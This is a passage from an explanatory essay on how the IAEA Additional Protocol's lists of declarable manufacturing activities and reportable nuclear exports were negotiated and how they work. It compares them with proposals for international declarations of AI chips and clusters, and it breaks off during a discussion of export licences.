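# The equipment lists of the IAEA Additional Protocol and lists of AI hardware to declare

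## What the Additional Protocol asks states to declare, and what AI hardware is

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks whether nuclear activities stay peaceful. It expands what the state must tell the agency and where inspectors may go. Every such agreement follows the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), which specialists usually call INFCIRC/540, its document number. The model text ends with two lists. Annex I lists fifteen activities, nearly all of them manufacturing, and a state must declare each location where any of them takes place. Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials for nuclear plants, and a state must report when it exports them.

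In the past few years, researchers who want international limits on artificial intelligence have proposed that governments track and declare the hardware that AI runs on. No treaty requires this. If one ever does, its drafters will have to specify which hardware counts in terms that both a customs officer and a factory manager can apply, as diplomats did for nuclear equipment in the 1990s.

### Safeguards and the gap that Iraq exposed

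"Safeguards" is the IAEA's name for its measures for checking that nuclear material and activities stay peaceful. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges every member other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state does so in a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the core of that agreement is bookkeeping. The state keeps accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium and reports what enters and leaves the country, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. The agency can also match the shipper's report of a transfer against the receiver's, a check that Goodman and Stern, in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (2023), describe as long-standing practice. (Mark Goodman worked at the US State Department and Warren Stern at Brookhaven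 National Laboratory.)

Records of nuclear material reveal little about industry. A workshop can make gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that concentrate the fissile isotope of uranium, without holding any uranium. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had a safeguards agreement in force. Goodman and Stern recount that the investigation revealed how far the programme relied on equipment and materials from abroad. Some of those imports had only nuclear uses, and others also had ordinary industrial uses. The exporting countries had no duty to tell the IAEA about either kind.

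In 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that takes most of the agency's decisions, set up a voluntary scheme for reporting nuclear exports. The Board approved the model protocol in May 1997. The model binds a state only once that state concludes its own protocol. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must then accept every measure in the model, while the nuclear-weapon states choose which to accept.

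The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 of the 191 states with a safeguards agreement had Additional Protocols in force on 30 June 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing protocols into force in 2026, and the IAEA's legal office dates Somalia's to 10 April. Adding these two suggests a total of about 146, though this is not an official count.

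### The two reporting duties

A declaration under the protocol covers much more than the two annexes. It also includes research on the nuclear fuel cycle, a description of every building on a nuclear site, the output of uranium mines, and plans for the next ten years. The annexes apply through two clauses of Article 2.

Article 2.a.(iv), which deals with manufacturing, requires "a description of the scale of operations" for each location where an Annex I activity takes place. The fifteen activities include manufacturing centrifuge rotor tubes (the thin-walled cylinders that spin), manufacturing reactor control rods, and building hot cells, which are heavily shielded chambers for handling radioactive objects by remote control. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. The state must then send an update by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar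 year, and must say so if nothing has changed.

The IAEA's model text never defines "scale of operations". The same article requires the estimated annual production capacity of a uranium mine and sets a threshold of ten metric tons for stocks of uranium that are not yet pure enough for fuel, but it gives no unit for a rotor-tube factory. A count of tubes made in the year would seem to satisfy the wording, and arguably so would a looser description of the plant's size. The state does have to describe each location separately and cannot send one national total.

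Article 2.a.(ix) deals with trade. For each export of an Annex II item the state must report four things:

- what the item is
- the quantity
- where in the receiving state the buyer intends to use it
- the date of export, or the expected date

Exporting states submit these reports every quarter, within sixty days of the quarter's end. Importing states do not have to report the same transfers, but if the IAEA specifically asks, they must confirm the exporter's information within sixty days of the request.

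States must declare exports much sooner than manufacturing. If a company ships a batch of rotor tubes abroad on 2 January 2026, the IAEA should know by the end of May. If another company opens a rotor-tube factory on the same day and sells only at home, its government can wait until 15 May 2027 to declare the factory. The declaration doesn't list the home sales as transactions, and reflects them, if at all, only in the description of the factory's scale.

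Neither duty requires a state to list the Annex II equipment it already owns, or to say where each piece has gone since it arrived. The IAEA learns what equipment crosses borders and where certain manufacturing happens, and it has to infer the rest.

Its analysts do that mostly by comparing one state's reported exports with another's imports, and both with commercial trade data. If trade data indicate a nuclear-related export that no government reported, the agency can write to the state for an explanation. An export report can also give the agency information about a country that has no protocol of its own, because the seller's government names the place of intended use. Goodman and Stern add that dated export records have helped the agency work out when certain activities started or stopped, and that the resulting timeline sometimes contradicted other information it had received.

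Over the longer term, Annex I declarations help show what a country's industry could make. The IAEA uses this information in its acquisition path analysis, which estimates how a state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each route would take. The agency sorts the routes into those that would take two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more, and it verifies most often and most intensively where the route is short.

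### When inspectors may visit

The protocol gives inspectors a right of "complementary access" to places beyond those under routine inspection. Article 4 limits this right: the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what states declare. On a nuclear site, inspectors may choose places selectively to assure themselves that nothing undeclared is going on. At a factory elsewhere that the state has declared under Annex I, or a place it has named in confirming an Annex II import, they may have access only if there is a question about whether the state's information is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it.

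The agency normally has to let the state explain first. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the agency gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and a list of what the inspectors will do. At the factory, inspectors may look around, measure radiation, take environmental samples (dust or swabs that could carry traces of uranium) and examine production and shipping records. The state can ask for "managed access", which protects trade secrets and other sensitive information but must still let inspectors resolve their question. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. The agency can therefore use the annexes to decide where to look if something seems wrong, but they do not subject any factory to scheduled inspections.

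### Supplier lists control sales

The annexes list things that states must declare, though first-time readers often mistake them for export controls. Other bodies write the export controls on nuclear goods, which serve a different purpose, although Annex II is derived from one of them.

The oldest list belongs to the Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states that first met in 1971. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material unless safeguards will apply to that material. The treaty does not specify which equipment this covers, so the committee published a list in 1974. Before licensing the export of a listed item, a government should get an assurance from the buyer's government that safeguards will apply.

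A second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published guidelines in 1978 with stricter conditions and a slightly longer list. People call this the trigger list, because the items on it trigger the demand for safeguards. Its main addition is equipment for handling uranium at earlier stages, such as plants that convert natural uranium into a form fit for nuclear use. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added a dual-use list for goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. Suppliers should refuse to send these goods to a nuclear programme outside safeguards or to any work on nuclear explosives.

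So a supplier list governs what a company may sell, to whom and on what terms, whereas the annexes cover only what a government must report. Rotor tubes, for example, are on the trigger list, so the seller's government should not license their export without safeguards in the receiving country. They are also in Annex II, so the same government must report the export to the IAEA. Makers typically shape the tubes with flow-forming or filament-winding machines, Goodman and Stern note, and both kinds of machine are on the dual-use list but not in Annex II. A government may therefore have to license the sale of such a machine without ever reporting it under the protocol. The IAEA learns of the machine only indirectly, when its owner starts making rotor tubes and the factory becomes an Annex I location.

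### AI hardware, from the chip to the cluster

Nuclear safeguards began with material and reached equipment some decades later. AI has no counterpart to uranium, so a system of AI declarations would have to begin with equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, names three crucial inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing hardware. It concentrates on hardware because a physical asset is easier to place under controls that others can check. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone who has them can copy.

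The smallest relevant piece of AI hardware is the accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are descended from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which once drew images for video games, and the best known is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. An accelerator needs a constant supply of numbers, so its maker mounts stacks of very fast memory beside the processor in the same package. A circuit board holds several of these packages and the wiring that carries power and data between them.

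A server is a complete computer that holds several accelerators, commonly eight, along with ordinary processors, storage, network adapters, power supplies and cooling. Servers slide into a rack, a steel cabinet about the height of a person. A rack may hold several separate servers, but in some recent designs the dozens of accelerators in one rack are so tightly connected that they behave much like a single machine.

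Cables and switches then join the racks into a network. Many servers form a cluster when the network is fast enough for them to work together on one task, and the building that houses the cluster is a data center. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators that must continually exchange results, so the network matters almost as much as the chips.

People often compare clusters built from different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. That is a little over $30,000 a chip, and sixteen chips fill two ordinary eight-chip servers.

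The boundary between AI hardware and other chips is unclear. Harack and colleagues caution that the most powerful consumer GPUs, the kind sold to gamers, are nearly as capable as chips made for AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, says in its *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper on verification that most GPUs made for use outside data centers are too weak to need monitoring for now. Both claims can be true, since the first covers only the strongest consumer GPUs, but a list would have to set a threshold somewhere between those and the majority.

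### Who has proposed AI declarations

Harack and colleagues examine which AI agreements states could verify. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on the computing done in data centers today, but that about five years of serious effort would probably make this possible. They suggest, as one of the first cooperative steps, that states expand their tracking of AI chips and the equipment that makes them. They expect declarations to need an outside check, provided in part by satellite imagery and intelligence work, which make it harder for a state to leave a site out.

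MIRI goes much further. It holds that building superintelligent AI with methods like today's would probably kill everyone, and its staff have drafted a treaty to prevent it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, locate existing AI chips and track new ones as they leave the factory. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Mandatory reporting is one of several ways to find the chips, along with supply-chain records, whistleblowers, inspections and monitoring of electricity use. MIRI's 2026 summary recommends tracking mainly chips rather than data centers, partly because many data centers train no AI and partly because so few companies can make the chips.

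The draft would require far more than the Additional Protocol does. The protocol's export reports begin when the protocol takes effect and leave out equipment already in place, while the draft would cover the existing stock. IAEA inspectors visit an Annex I factory only to clear up a question, while the draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. The heaviest duties would fall on the United States and China, two of the five states that may choose which of the protocol's measures to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

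## How the list of declarable manufacturing activities was drafted

The diplomats who negotiated the Additional Protocol took Annex II from an existing list. They had nothing to copy for Annex I, because no earlier body had agreed which factories a government should report, so they argued over it item by item. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the argument from the records of the meetings.

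The IAEA Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, first asked for reports on manufacturing in early 1992, when it proposed that states report their stocks and domestic production of sensitive equipment by location, as well as their exports and imports. Russia supported the proposal, but Canada objected to reporting production, the United States to reporting production or stocks, and Japan to the proposal as a whole. By May the Secretariat had dropped production and stocks, so the voluntary reporting scheme of 1993 covered only trade. Reports on stocks were never proposed again, but manufacturing returned in November 1993, when the Secretariat's programme for testing new safeguards measures included declarations by states on the manufacture of certain equipment. In February 1995 the Secretariat said it would like states to identify domestic manufacturers of major nuclear items "where known".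 By May 1996 this request had become a draft article with a list of sixteen items.

### Sixteen items from a model of the fuel cycle

The Secretariat drew the sixteen items from what it called its physical model, a description of every activity involved in turning raw uranium into weapons-usable material and then into a weapon. The staff picked manufacturing directly related to reactors, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing, which is the recovery of plutonium and uranium from used fuel. They wanted to see where a country had an industry that could support nuclear work outside its declared programme, and to be able to give an assurance that the declared factories served only the declared programme.

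Seven items covered enrichment, one for each method: centrifuges, porous membranes, lasers, magnets, chemical exchange, nozzles and plasma. Five more covered reactors or used fuel: zircaloy tubes to hold the fuel, heavy water and graphite to slow the neutrons, control rods, and shielded flasks for transporting used fuel. The remaining four were beryllium, boron-10, enriched lithium and tritium.

The Secretariat deliberately kept the list short. It told delegates that it wanted to pick up at least one element of the infrastructure behind each activity, and it generally named one or two telling components and left out the rest. For gas centrifuges, for example, it did not list the bearings, motor, housing or end caps.

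In June 1996 the Board of Governors set up Committee 24 to turn the Secretariat's third draft into an agreed text. It met in July and October 1996 and in January and April 1997, and its chairman circulated revised drafts during this period.

### Production figures and maintenance

Draft 3 required states to describe the work at each location and give its "present annual production and approximate annual production capacity". Brazil wanted to remove both figures because it considered them sensitive information that a state should have the right to withhold. Belgium wanted to remove only the production figure, which it thought companies would be reluctant to reveal. Switzerland wanted to replace the whole clause with a general profile of the country's nuclear industry.

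The United States defended asking for both capacity and output because the agency could compare them. Suppose a plant can make 10,000 rotor tubes a year and its government reports an output of 1,000. Either the plant is mostly idle or someone is receiving tubes that the government has not declared, and inspectors would have a reason to ask which. Germany replied that order-of-magnitude estimates would be enough to reveal such a gap. The Secretariat said only that it needed sufficient information to check that the work fitted the state's declared nuclear programme.

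The chairman noted that several states wanted something more general, and proposed "a description of the scale of operations for each location" in Draft 5. Nobody commented further, and the phrase went into the treaty. Rosenthal and colleagues found no discussion of what the phrase meant.

The only consensus on record was that the data did not need to be precise. This went most against the American position, because a government can describe the scale of a factory with a single figure, which cannot show a gap between capacity and output.

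Delegates knew that governments would need more explanation than a treaty could hold, so they asked the Secretariat for reporting guidelines. The first version appeared in August 1997. A revision, the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), says that it is advice and that only the protocol binds states. A government therefore does not break its agreement merely by reporting less about a factory than the guidelines recommend.

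For companies, the duty means some yearly paperwork, which in the United States goes to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to BIS's *Report Handbook for Locations*, a maker of zirconium tubes sends a certification, a contact form and a form on its manufacturing by 31 January, or a single "no changes" form if nothing has changed. BIS expected about 129 companies and other bodies to file reports of all kinds under the protocol and to spend 3,357 hours a year on them, an average of 26 hours each.

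Draft 3 also covered maintenance, which Argentina, Egypt, Germany and Spain asked the committee to delete. The Secretariat resisted, arguing that even a state that uses sensitive equipment without making or assembling it must have someone maintain it. It was particularly worried about electromagnetic separators, which enrich uranium by bending beams of its ions with magnets. Uranium collects inside these machines, and the enriched uranium that workers recover during maintenance adds significantly to the plant's output.

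Maintenance nevertheless disappeared from the next draft. The committee accepted that a state would rarely, if ever, do only maintenance at a place it did not already have to report for another reason. One maintenance activity, the decontamination of flasks for used fuel, stayed in the draft until January 1997. The Secretariat gave it up because such work almost always happens on nuclear sites, where states declare every building anyway.

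Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that where an entry covers "manufacture or assembly", a state needs to report only one of the two for each location and may choose which.

### "Capable of" enriching, or "for" enriching

In October 1996 the United States asked the committee to strike "uranium" from the centrifuge item and opposed adding "uranium or plutonium" to any other enrichment item. Industry also separates the isotopes of lighter elements, and the American delegates wanted declarations to include any equipment for that work that could be adapted to uranium or plutonium. Germany objected that governments should not be expected to recognise every non-nuclear technology that could be adapted in this way.

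Germany had a practical point, because an official can ask a company what it makes and who buys it, but judging what a machine could do after modification requires understanding both the machine and the enrichment process. The official would also have to make this judgment for private firms that, as Rosenthal and colleagues note, nuclear regulators did not generally oversee.

The first item in the chairman's Draft 4 was the manufacture of rotor tubes or the assembly of centrifuges "[capable of] [for] enriching nuclear material". The square brackets marked wording that negotiators had not settled, and five more enrichment items contained the same pair. A company that builds laser systems to separate isotopes for hospitals would have nothing to report if the treaty used "for", but with "capable of", somebody would first have to find out whether the same lasers could work on uranium.

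Neither wording was adopted. In January 1997 Canada put forward a new list that defined most items by pointing to entries in Annex II, many of which begin with the phrase "especially designed or prepared". That phrase refers to the purpose an item was made for, so the outcome was closer to "for" than to "capable of". In a separate debate on exports that month, US delegates called tests of this sort subjective, because they depend on what the exporting country believes or intends, and said they preferred technical parameters. The Annex II entries usually include some technical parameters as well.

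### Canada's list and the final fifteen

Canada had consulted other delegations informally, and it told the committee that those it had consulted generally supported the result. Its list had fifteen items, and so does the treaty. Twelve of the Secretariat's sixteen survived in some form, four materials dropped out, and three new items came in:

| Activity in the final Annex I | In the Secretariat's 1996 list? | Where the definition is |
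|---|---|---|
| (i) Making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling gas centrifuges | Yes | Annex II, 5.1.1(b) and the note to 5.1 |
| (ii) Making diffusion barriers | Yes | Annex II, 5.3.1(a) |
| (iii) Making or assembling laser-based systems | Yes, with maintenance | Annex II, 5.7 |
| (iv) Making or assembling electromagnetic isotope separators | Yes, with maintenance | Annex II, 5.9.1 |
| (v) Making or assembling columns or extraction equipment | Yes, with maintenance | Annex II, seven entries under 5.6 |
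| (vi) Making aerodynamic separation nozzles or vortex tubes | Yes, with maintenance | Annex II, 5.5.1 and 5.5.2 |
| (vii) Making or assembling uranium plasma generation systems | Yes, with maintenance | Annex II, 5.8.3 |
| (viii) Making zirconium tubes | Yes | Annex II, 1.6 |
| (ix) Making or upgrading heavy water or deuterium | Yes | Annex I itself |
| (x) Making nuclear-grade graphite | Yes, with machining | Annex I itself |
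| (xi) Making flasks for irradiated fuel | Yes, with maintenance | Annex I itself |
| (xii) Making reactor control rods | Yes | Annex II, 1.4 |
| (xiii) Making criticality-safe tanks and vessels | No | Annex II, 3.2 and 3.4 |
| (xiv) Making chopping machines for irradiated fuel | No | Annex II, 3.1 |
| (xv) Building hot cells | No | Annex I itself |

The three additions all relate to reprocessing, which the Secretariat's list had hardly covered. Austria had suggested the chopping machines, which cut up used fuel so that acid can dissolve it, and the United States had suggested the hot cells. The tanks, whose shape or materials prevent a chain reaction in the liquid inside, first appeared in Canada's list.

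Eleven of the fifteen items in Annex I take their definitions from Annex II. Goodman and Stern name hot cells as the only exception, but the treaty text also defines heavy water, graphite and flasks without referring to Annex II. Reusing the definitions saved the committee a lot of drafting, since Annex II contains 42 pages of technical description. It also brought in limits that suppliers had written for exports. For instance, the entry for zirconium tubes applies to quantities above 500 kilograms in twelve months. Read literally, this could mean that a factory making 400 kilograms a year falls outside Annex I, but the wording is unclear.

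Countries also disagreed briefly over heavy water. Canada's list covered the manufacture of heavy water "for nuclear reactor use", and Australia, Austria, Greece and France wanted those words removed. They compared two countries that have identical heavy-water plants, but only one of the countries also runs a CANDU, the Canadian reactor type that uses heavy water. The country with the reactor would have to declare its plant. The other could say that its heavy water had no nuclear use and declare nothing, even though its plant would be harder to explain. Germany, Sweden, Mexico and the United States wanted to keep the words.

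The committee took them out, and Australia then said it understood that states would report the manufacture of heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite for all purposes. The United States and Britain agreed. Germany answered that in the search for consensus "it was sometimes helpful not to be very explicit on points of detail". The final text supports Australia's reading, because Annex I defines both materials by their physical properties alone, whereas the matching entries in Annex II mention reactor use and set minimum quantities.

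### Tritium, beryllium and boron-10

The committee's biggest argument about Annex I was over three materials that Canada had left out. Beryllium, a light metal, reflects neutrons back into a reactor core, while the isotope boron-10 absorbs them. Weapon designers use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to increase the yield of a fission bomb, which they call boosting. A fourth material, enriched lithium, had already been dropped after the October meetings.

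Greece, Sweden, Austria and Finland wanted beryllium on the list. They saw it as a sign of what a country's industry could do, and pointed out that it could help a research reactor produce strategic materials. Japan, Algeria and the United States answered that other substances, including plain water, can also reflect neutrons. Delegates were similarly divided over boron-10.

Australia, Algeria, New Zealand and Austria argued that thermonuclear weapons require tritium and that a reasonably competent country could build a boosted weapon at its first attempt. Japan, Canada and France opposed them. Japan had argued in October that nobody can make a hydrogen bomb without an atomic bomb, so tritium is not a concern if safeguards prevent the atomic bomb. That argument assumes that the rest of the safeguards system works, which the new declarations were meant to help check.

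Richard Hooper, who then directed the IAEA's Division of Concepts and Planning, gave the committee a more general way to decide. He said the list was meant to identify all known processes for obtaining nuclear material and the signs of each. He added that some signs were "necessary and sufficient conditions for the presence of a process producing nuclear material", while others were "only indicative" (quoted from the record in Mayhew 2022, *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*).

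A sign is necessary if the process cannot run without it, and sufficient if finding it proves that the process exists. Hooper classed beryllium as merely indicative because other means can produce the same effect. Boron-10 mattered more to him because it goes into control rods and helps prevent accidental chain reactions, but it has other uses, so its presence is not necessarily suspicious. He treated tritium differently because its existence shows that nuclear material exists somewhere. Tritium is rare in nature, and Mayhew notes that in practice it comes only from nuclear reactors.

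Tritium passes only half of the test. It is sufficient evidence of a reactor but not a necessary part of one, because a reactor can run without anyone collecting the tritium. The case for listing it is still much stronger than the case for beryllium, which fails both halves. Boron-10 also fails both, and omitting it left a smaller gap than it might seem, because Annex I still covers the manufacture of control rods and of criticality-safe tanks, some of which have boron in their walls.

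The committee left out all three materials. The Secretariat agreed, and the chairman told delegates that the materials did not attract enough support. He strongly encouraged states to volunteer information about them, and no one objected. Goodman and Stern add that he kept the part of the list on which everyone agreed and said the rest could be dealt with by later amendment. Delegates therefore decided the contents by consensus, and the final list does not follow Hooper's distinction consistently. For example, it includes hot cells, although the protocol itself mentions hot cells that handle irradiated objects containing no nuclear material.

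Mayhew would reopen the question of tritium. He accepts that it may be impractical for states to declare every place that could produce it, since many power reactors could, and proposes instead that they declare facilities that specialise in extracting it from heavy water or irradiated material. He is concerned partly that a government could acquire tritium for weapons under cover of fusion experiments. DEMO, a planned demonstration fusion power plant, would need roughly 300 grams of tritium a day. Fusion would also weaken Hooper's reason for listing tritium, because a fusion plant would breed it from lithium, without uranium or plutonium, and a stock of tritium would no longer prove that nuclear material was present. The case for a declaration would then have to depend on the use of tritium in weapons.

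### Rotor tubes, centrifuges and bellows

The first item in Annex I covers two activities, making rotor tubes and assembling gas centrifuges. For the tubes, it refers to entry 5.1.1(b) of Annex II, which limits their thickness, diameter and material. For the centrifuges, it refers to the introductory note to entry 5.1, which describes a thin-walled cylinder spinning upright in a vacuum, with a baffle inside and fixed tubes that feed and extract the uranium gas.

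Entry 5.1.1 lists five kinds of rotating component:

- (a) complete rotor assemblies
- (b) rotor tubes
- (c) rings or bellows
- (d) baffles
- (e) top and bottom caps

Of the centrifuge rotor components in Annex II, Annex I refers only to (b), rotor tubes. A bellows is a short cylinder with a fold in its wall, and it joins rotor tubes end to end so that a centrifuge can have a longer rotor. Making bellows alone is not a declarable activity under Annex I, even though Annex II lists bellows next to rotor tubes. The best argument to the contrary is that a bellows is itself a thin-walled cylinder, with dimensions that would fit the rotor-tube entry. But Annex II gives bellows a separate entry, which Annex I does not cite.

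Suppose a country has four workshops, none of them on a nuclear site. The first makes rotor tubes, so the state must declare it. The second makes only bellows, so the state has nothing to declare under Annex I, but it must report any exports of the bellows under Annex II. The third buys all its parts and builds finished centrifuges, so the state must declare it as a place of assembly. The fourth only joins tubes and bellows into rotors, and it is less clear whether the state must declare it. Annex I does not mention complete rotors, which are entry 5.1.1(a) of Annex II, and a rotor without its housing and gas tubes is arguably not yet a centrifuge.

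National rules can reproduce these limits exactly. The American regulations for companies, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 783* (2014), repeat the treaty's wording on rotor tubes and centrifuge assembly, and still did in August 2026. An American firm that makes bellows and no other centrifuge part therefore does not have to file a manufacturing report for them.

Leaving out bellows matters little for an open programme, because bellows are useless without tubes and the state must declare whoever makes the tubes or assembles the machines. It matters more if a government secretly buys its tubes abroad, makes bellows at home and hides the assembly plant. The bellows maker might then be an ordinary engineering firm with nothing to hide. A yearly report on its work could give the IAEA a reason to ask questions, but the protocol does not require one.

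## How the suppliers' export list became the list of declarable equipment

Committee 24 argued over Annex I line by line but accepted Annex II almost without discussion. Exporting countries had been developing the Annex II list since the 1970s to decide which sales required safeguards. The IAEA adopted the list in 1993 for a voluntary reporting scheme, and the protocol then required countries to report exports of the same items.

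### The suppliers' lists and the proposals of 1992

The Zangger Committee drew up its 1974 list over three years of informal meetings in Vienna. According to the committee's paper for a United Nations conference in 2000, fifteen states that sold nuclear goods, or expected to, took part under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. A second memorandum set out how exporting states should make sure safeguards would apply, but Goodman and Stern note that it did not require them to tell the IAEA anything.

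The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list followed in February 1978, and its text seems to have stayed the same for fourteen years. The Federation of American Scientists' chronology, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, shows only letters from individual governments until July 1992, when the group issued a revised list. The governments told the IAEA that they wanted to clarify parts of the list.

The group was also aligning its list with Zangger's. A British diplomatic record, *Pages 79-80 from FCO 177-96* (2023), describes a meeting at which the chair limited the work to that task and left other changes for later. The American delegates suggested that the Zangger list might in future become a subset of the trigger list.

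Meanwhile the IAEA Secretariat was looking for a way to learn about nuclear trade. Its first proposal, in February 1992, would have made reporting compulsory and allowed the agency to verify the reports. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements would have reported all their trade in listed items, and other states would have reported only their trade with those states. The Board objected, and in June the Secretariat proposed a plan without verification. Every state would report its exports and imports of listed equipment within sixty days of the end of each quarter, a deadline the protocol later adopted for exports. The attached list drew on both the Zangger list and the trigger list.

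Rosenthal and colleagues report that the developed countries generally supported the plan. The Group of 77, the caucus of developing countries, insisted on more time. The Board asked the Secretariat to revise the paper and agreed that states willing to report could start in the meantime.

### A list taken "for reasons of convenience only"

By early 1993 most of the major supplier states had told the Secretariat that they would provide significant parts of the information. The Director General proposed a voluntary "universal" reporting system, which the Board endorsed on 24 February. According to *Panel Discussion* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), a summary of a conference session on the annexes, the Board encouraged states to report their exports and imports of nuclear material and their exports of listed equipment. It only invited them to report their imports of equipment and their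 production of nuclear material.

For the equipment, the Board took over the suppliers' trigger list in its July 1992 version "as a practical measure and for reasons of convenience only". The practical reason was simple: as Sevini and colleagues put it, nobody wanted to negotiate a whole new list. The word "only" had a political purpose. The Group of 77 had taken no part in writing the trigger list, which set conditions on what its members could buy, and it did not want to appear to endorse the exporters' work. It asked the Board to make four points clear:

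- reporting was voluntary
- the scheme did not provide for verification
- using the list did not mean approving of the suppliers' group or its work
- changes to the list would enter the scheme only once the Board had approved them

The chairman included all four in the summing-up, which the Board approved.

The condition about changes has mattered longest. The Secretariat had expected states to use the suppliers' list "as amended from time to time", which could arguably have brought new revisions into the scheme automatically. The Group of 77's condition prevented a group of exporters from changing what the IAEA asked of its other members, but it also meant that the scheme's list would fall behind the suppliers' list unless someone brought each change to the Board.

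The Secretariat has twice proposed changes to the scheme's list. In December 1994 the Board adopted changes that the suppliers had published in April. These added an entry for uranium conversion plants, revised the section on enrichment and amended the entry for reactor coolant pumps. In March 1996 the Board adopted a new definition of nuclear-grade graphite, which the suppliers had published the previous October. The Secretariat has proposed no change to the list since the Board approved the model protocol in 1997.

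The scheme still exists, but states hardly use it. According to the IAEA's safeguards report for 2022, 35 states and the European Union were participating, but few states had sent reports. Goodman and Stern say this is because compulsory reporting under the protocol has replaced the scheme. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, had hoped for this in October 1997, when he complained that the scheme was voluntary and that not all states took part. He also expected that compulsory reporting would require governments to have some form of export control, so that they knew what was entering and leaving the country.

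### Committee 24 accepts the list

In October 1996 the Secretariat told Committee 24 that it wanted to make the voluntary reports a legal obligation. Its drafts referred to the Board paper of 1993 instead of including a list. Argentina, Austria, Egypt, Finland, Slovakia and Spain asked for the list to go into an annex. Germany and Switzerland preferred to cite the suppliers' own document, which would have written the work of the suppliers' group directly into the treaty, but the chairman chose an annex.

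Delegates discussed the contents of the annex for a small part of one meeting in January 1997. Germany asked them to accept it as it stood, without going into detail. Austria reminded them that work on the list had begun in the early 1970s and that several conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had endorsed it. Austria wanted only to remove the word "voluntary" from the title. The Secretariat added that no list had been discussed longer or in more detail by more experts. The chairman said he would assume that the annex was acceptable, and in April, when nobody had commented further, he took the matter as settled.

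The Secretariat had a good argument for the technical quality of the definitions. But the experts had mostly worked for exporting countries, and they had been deciding which sales should require safeguards. In their account of the meetings, Rosenthal and colleagues do not discuss whether these were also the items the IAEA most needed to hear about.

### Which version of the trigger list is in the treaty

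Specialists disagree about which version the committee adopted. Goodman and Stern say that Annex II corresponds to the trigger list of April 1994. Rosenthal and colleagues call it identical to Revision 2, published in October 1995, and Sevini and colleagues also trace it to Revision 2. In the model protocol as the IAEA printed it in 1997, a footnote describes Annex II as the list that the Board agreed on 24 February 1993 to use for the voluntary scheme, "as subsequently amended by the Board", and does not mention either version.

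The graphite entry in Annex II matches Revision 2 of the suppliers' list more closely than the April 1994 version. The 1994 version, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export of Nuclear* (1994), covers all graphite above a certain purity and density if exports to one country exceed 30 metric tons in twelve months. Revision 2, in the IAEA's *Nuclear Transfers* (1995), covers only graphite "for use in a nuclear reactor" and leaves it to the exporting government to decide whether a shipment is for that use. Annex II has the same limit and the same note about the government's decision, except that the note begins "For the purpose of reporting" instead of "For the purpose of export control".

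Annex II therefore cannot be simply the April 1994 text. Goodman and Stern's own chronology shows that the Board adopted the new graphite definition in March 1996, more than a year before it approved the protocol. Annex II is not identical to Revision 2 either, because it leaves out several of the suppliers' notes and all of their rules on technology. Revision 2 is still the better match for the definitions of equipment and materials. Revision 2's cover note mentions no change to any definition except the one for graphite, so the disagreement has little effect on the other entries.

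The difference between the 1994 wording and Annex II affects graphite exporters. Suppose a company ships 40 metric tons of very pure graphite to a foreign maker of furnace parts. Under the 1994 wording, the shipment would be on the list. Under Annex II, the exporting government can decide that the graphite is not for a reactor and report nothing. If the company made the graphite itself, the state must still declare the factory, because the Annex I entry for graphite applies regardless of how the graphite will be used.

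### The seven categories

Annex II groups its entries by the kind of plant they belong to:

1. reactors and equipment for them, such as pressure vessels, control rods and coolant pumps
2. non-nuclear materials for reactors, meaning heavy water, other deuterium compounds and graphite
3. plants for reprocessing used fuel, and equipment for them
4. plants for making fuel elements
5. plants for separating the isotopes of uranium, and equipment for them
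6. plants for producing heavy water and deuterium, and equipment for them
7. plants for converting uranium from one chemical form to another, and equipment for them

The 1993 list had no entry for uranium conversion, which an amendment added in 1994. Enrichment takes up more than a third of the annex, partly because each method needs its own machinery. A few entries, including graphite and heavy water, have minimum quantities. A state has to report heavy water exports only if one country receives more than 200 kilograms of deuterium in twelve months. Most equipment has no minimum, so a state must report the export of even a single pressure vessel.

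### Licences or actual exports

Delegates disagreed much more about which event a state should report. A government knows when it has licensed an export, but a licence only permits the export. If a government licenses the sale of 100 pumps in March, and the company ships 60 in November and cancels the rest, a report of the licence would give the IAEA the wrong quantity and date. However, the IAEA would receive that report before the pumps were delivered.

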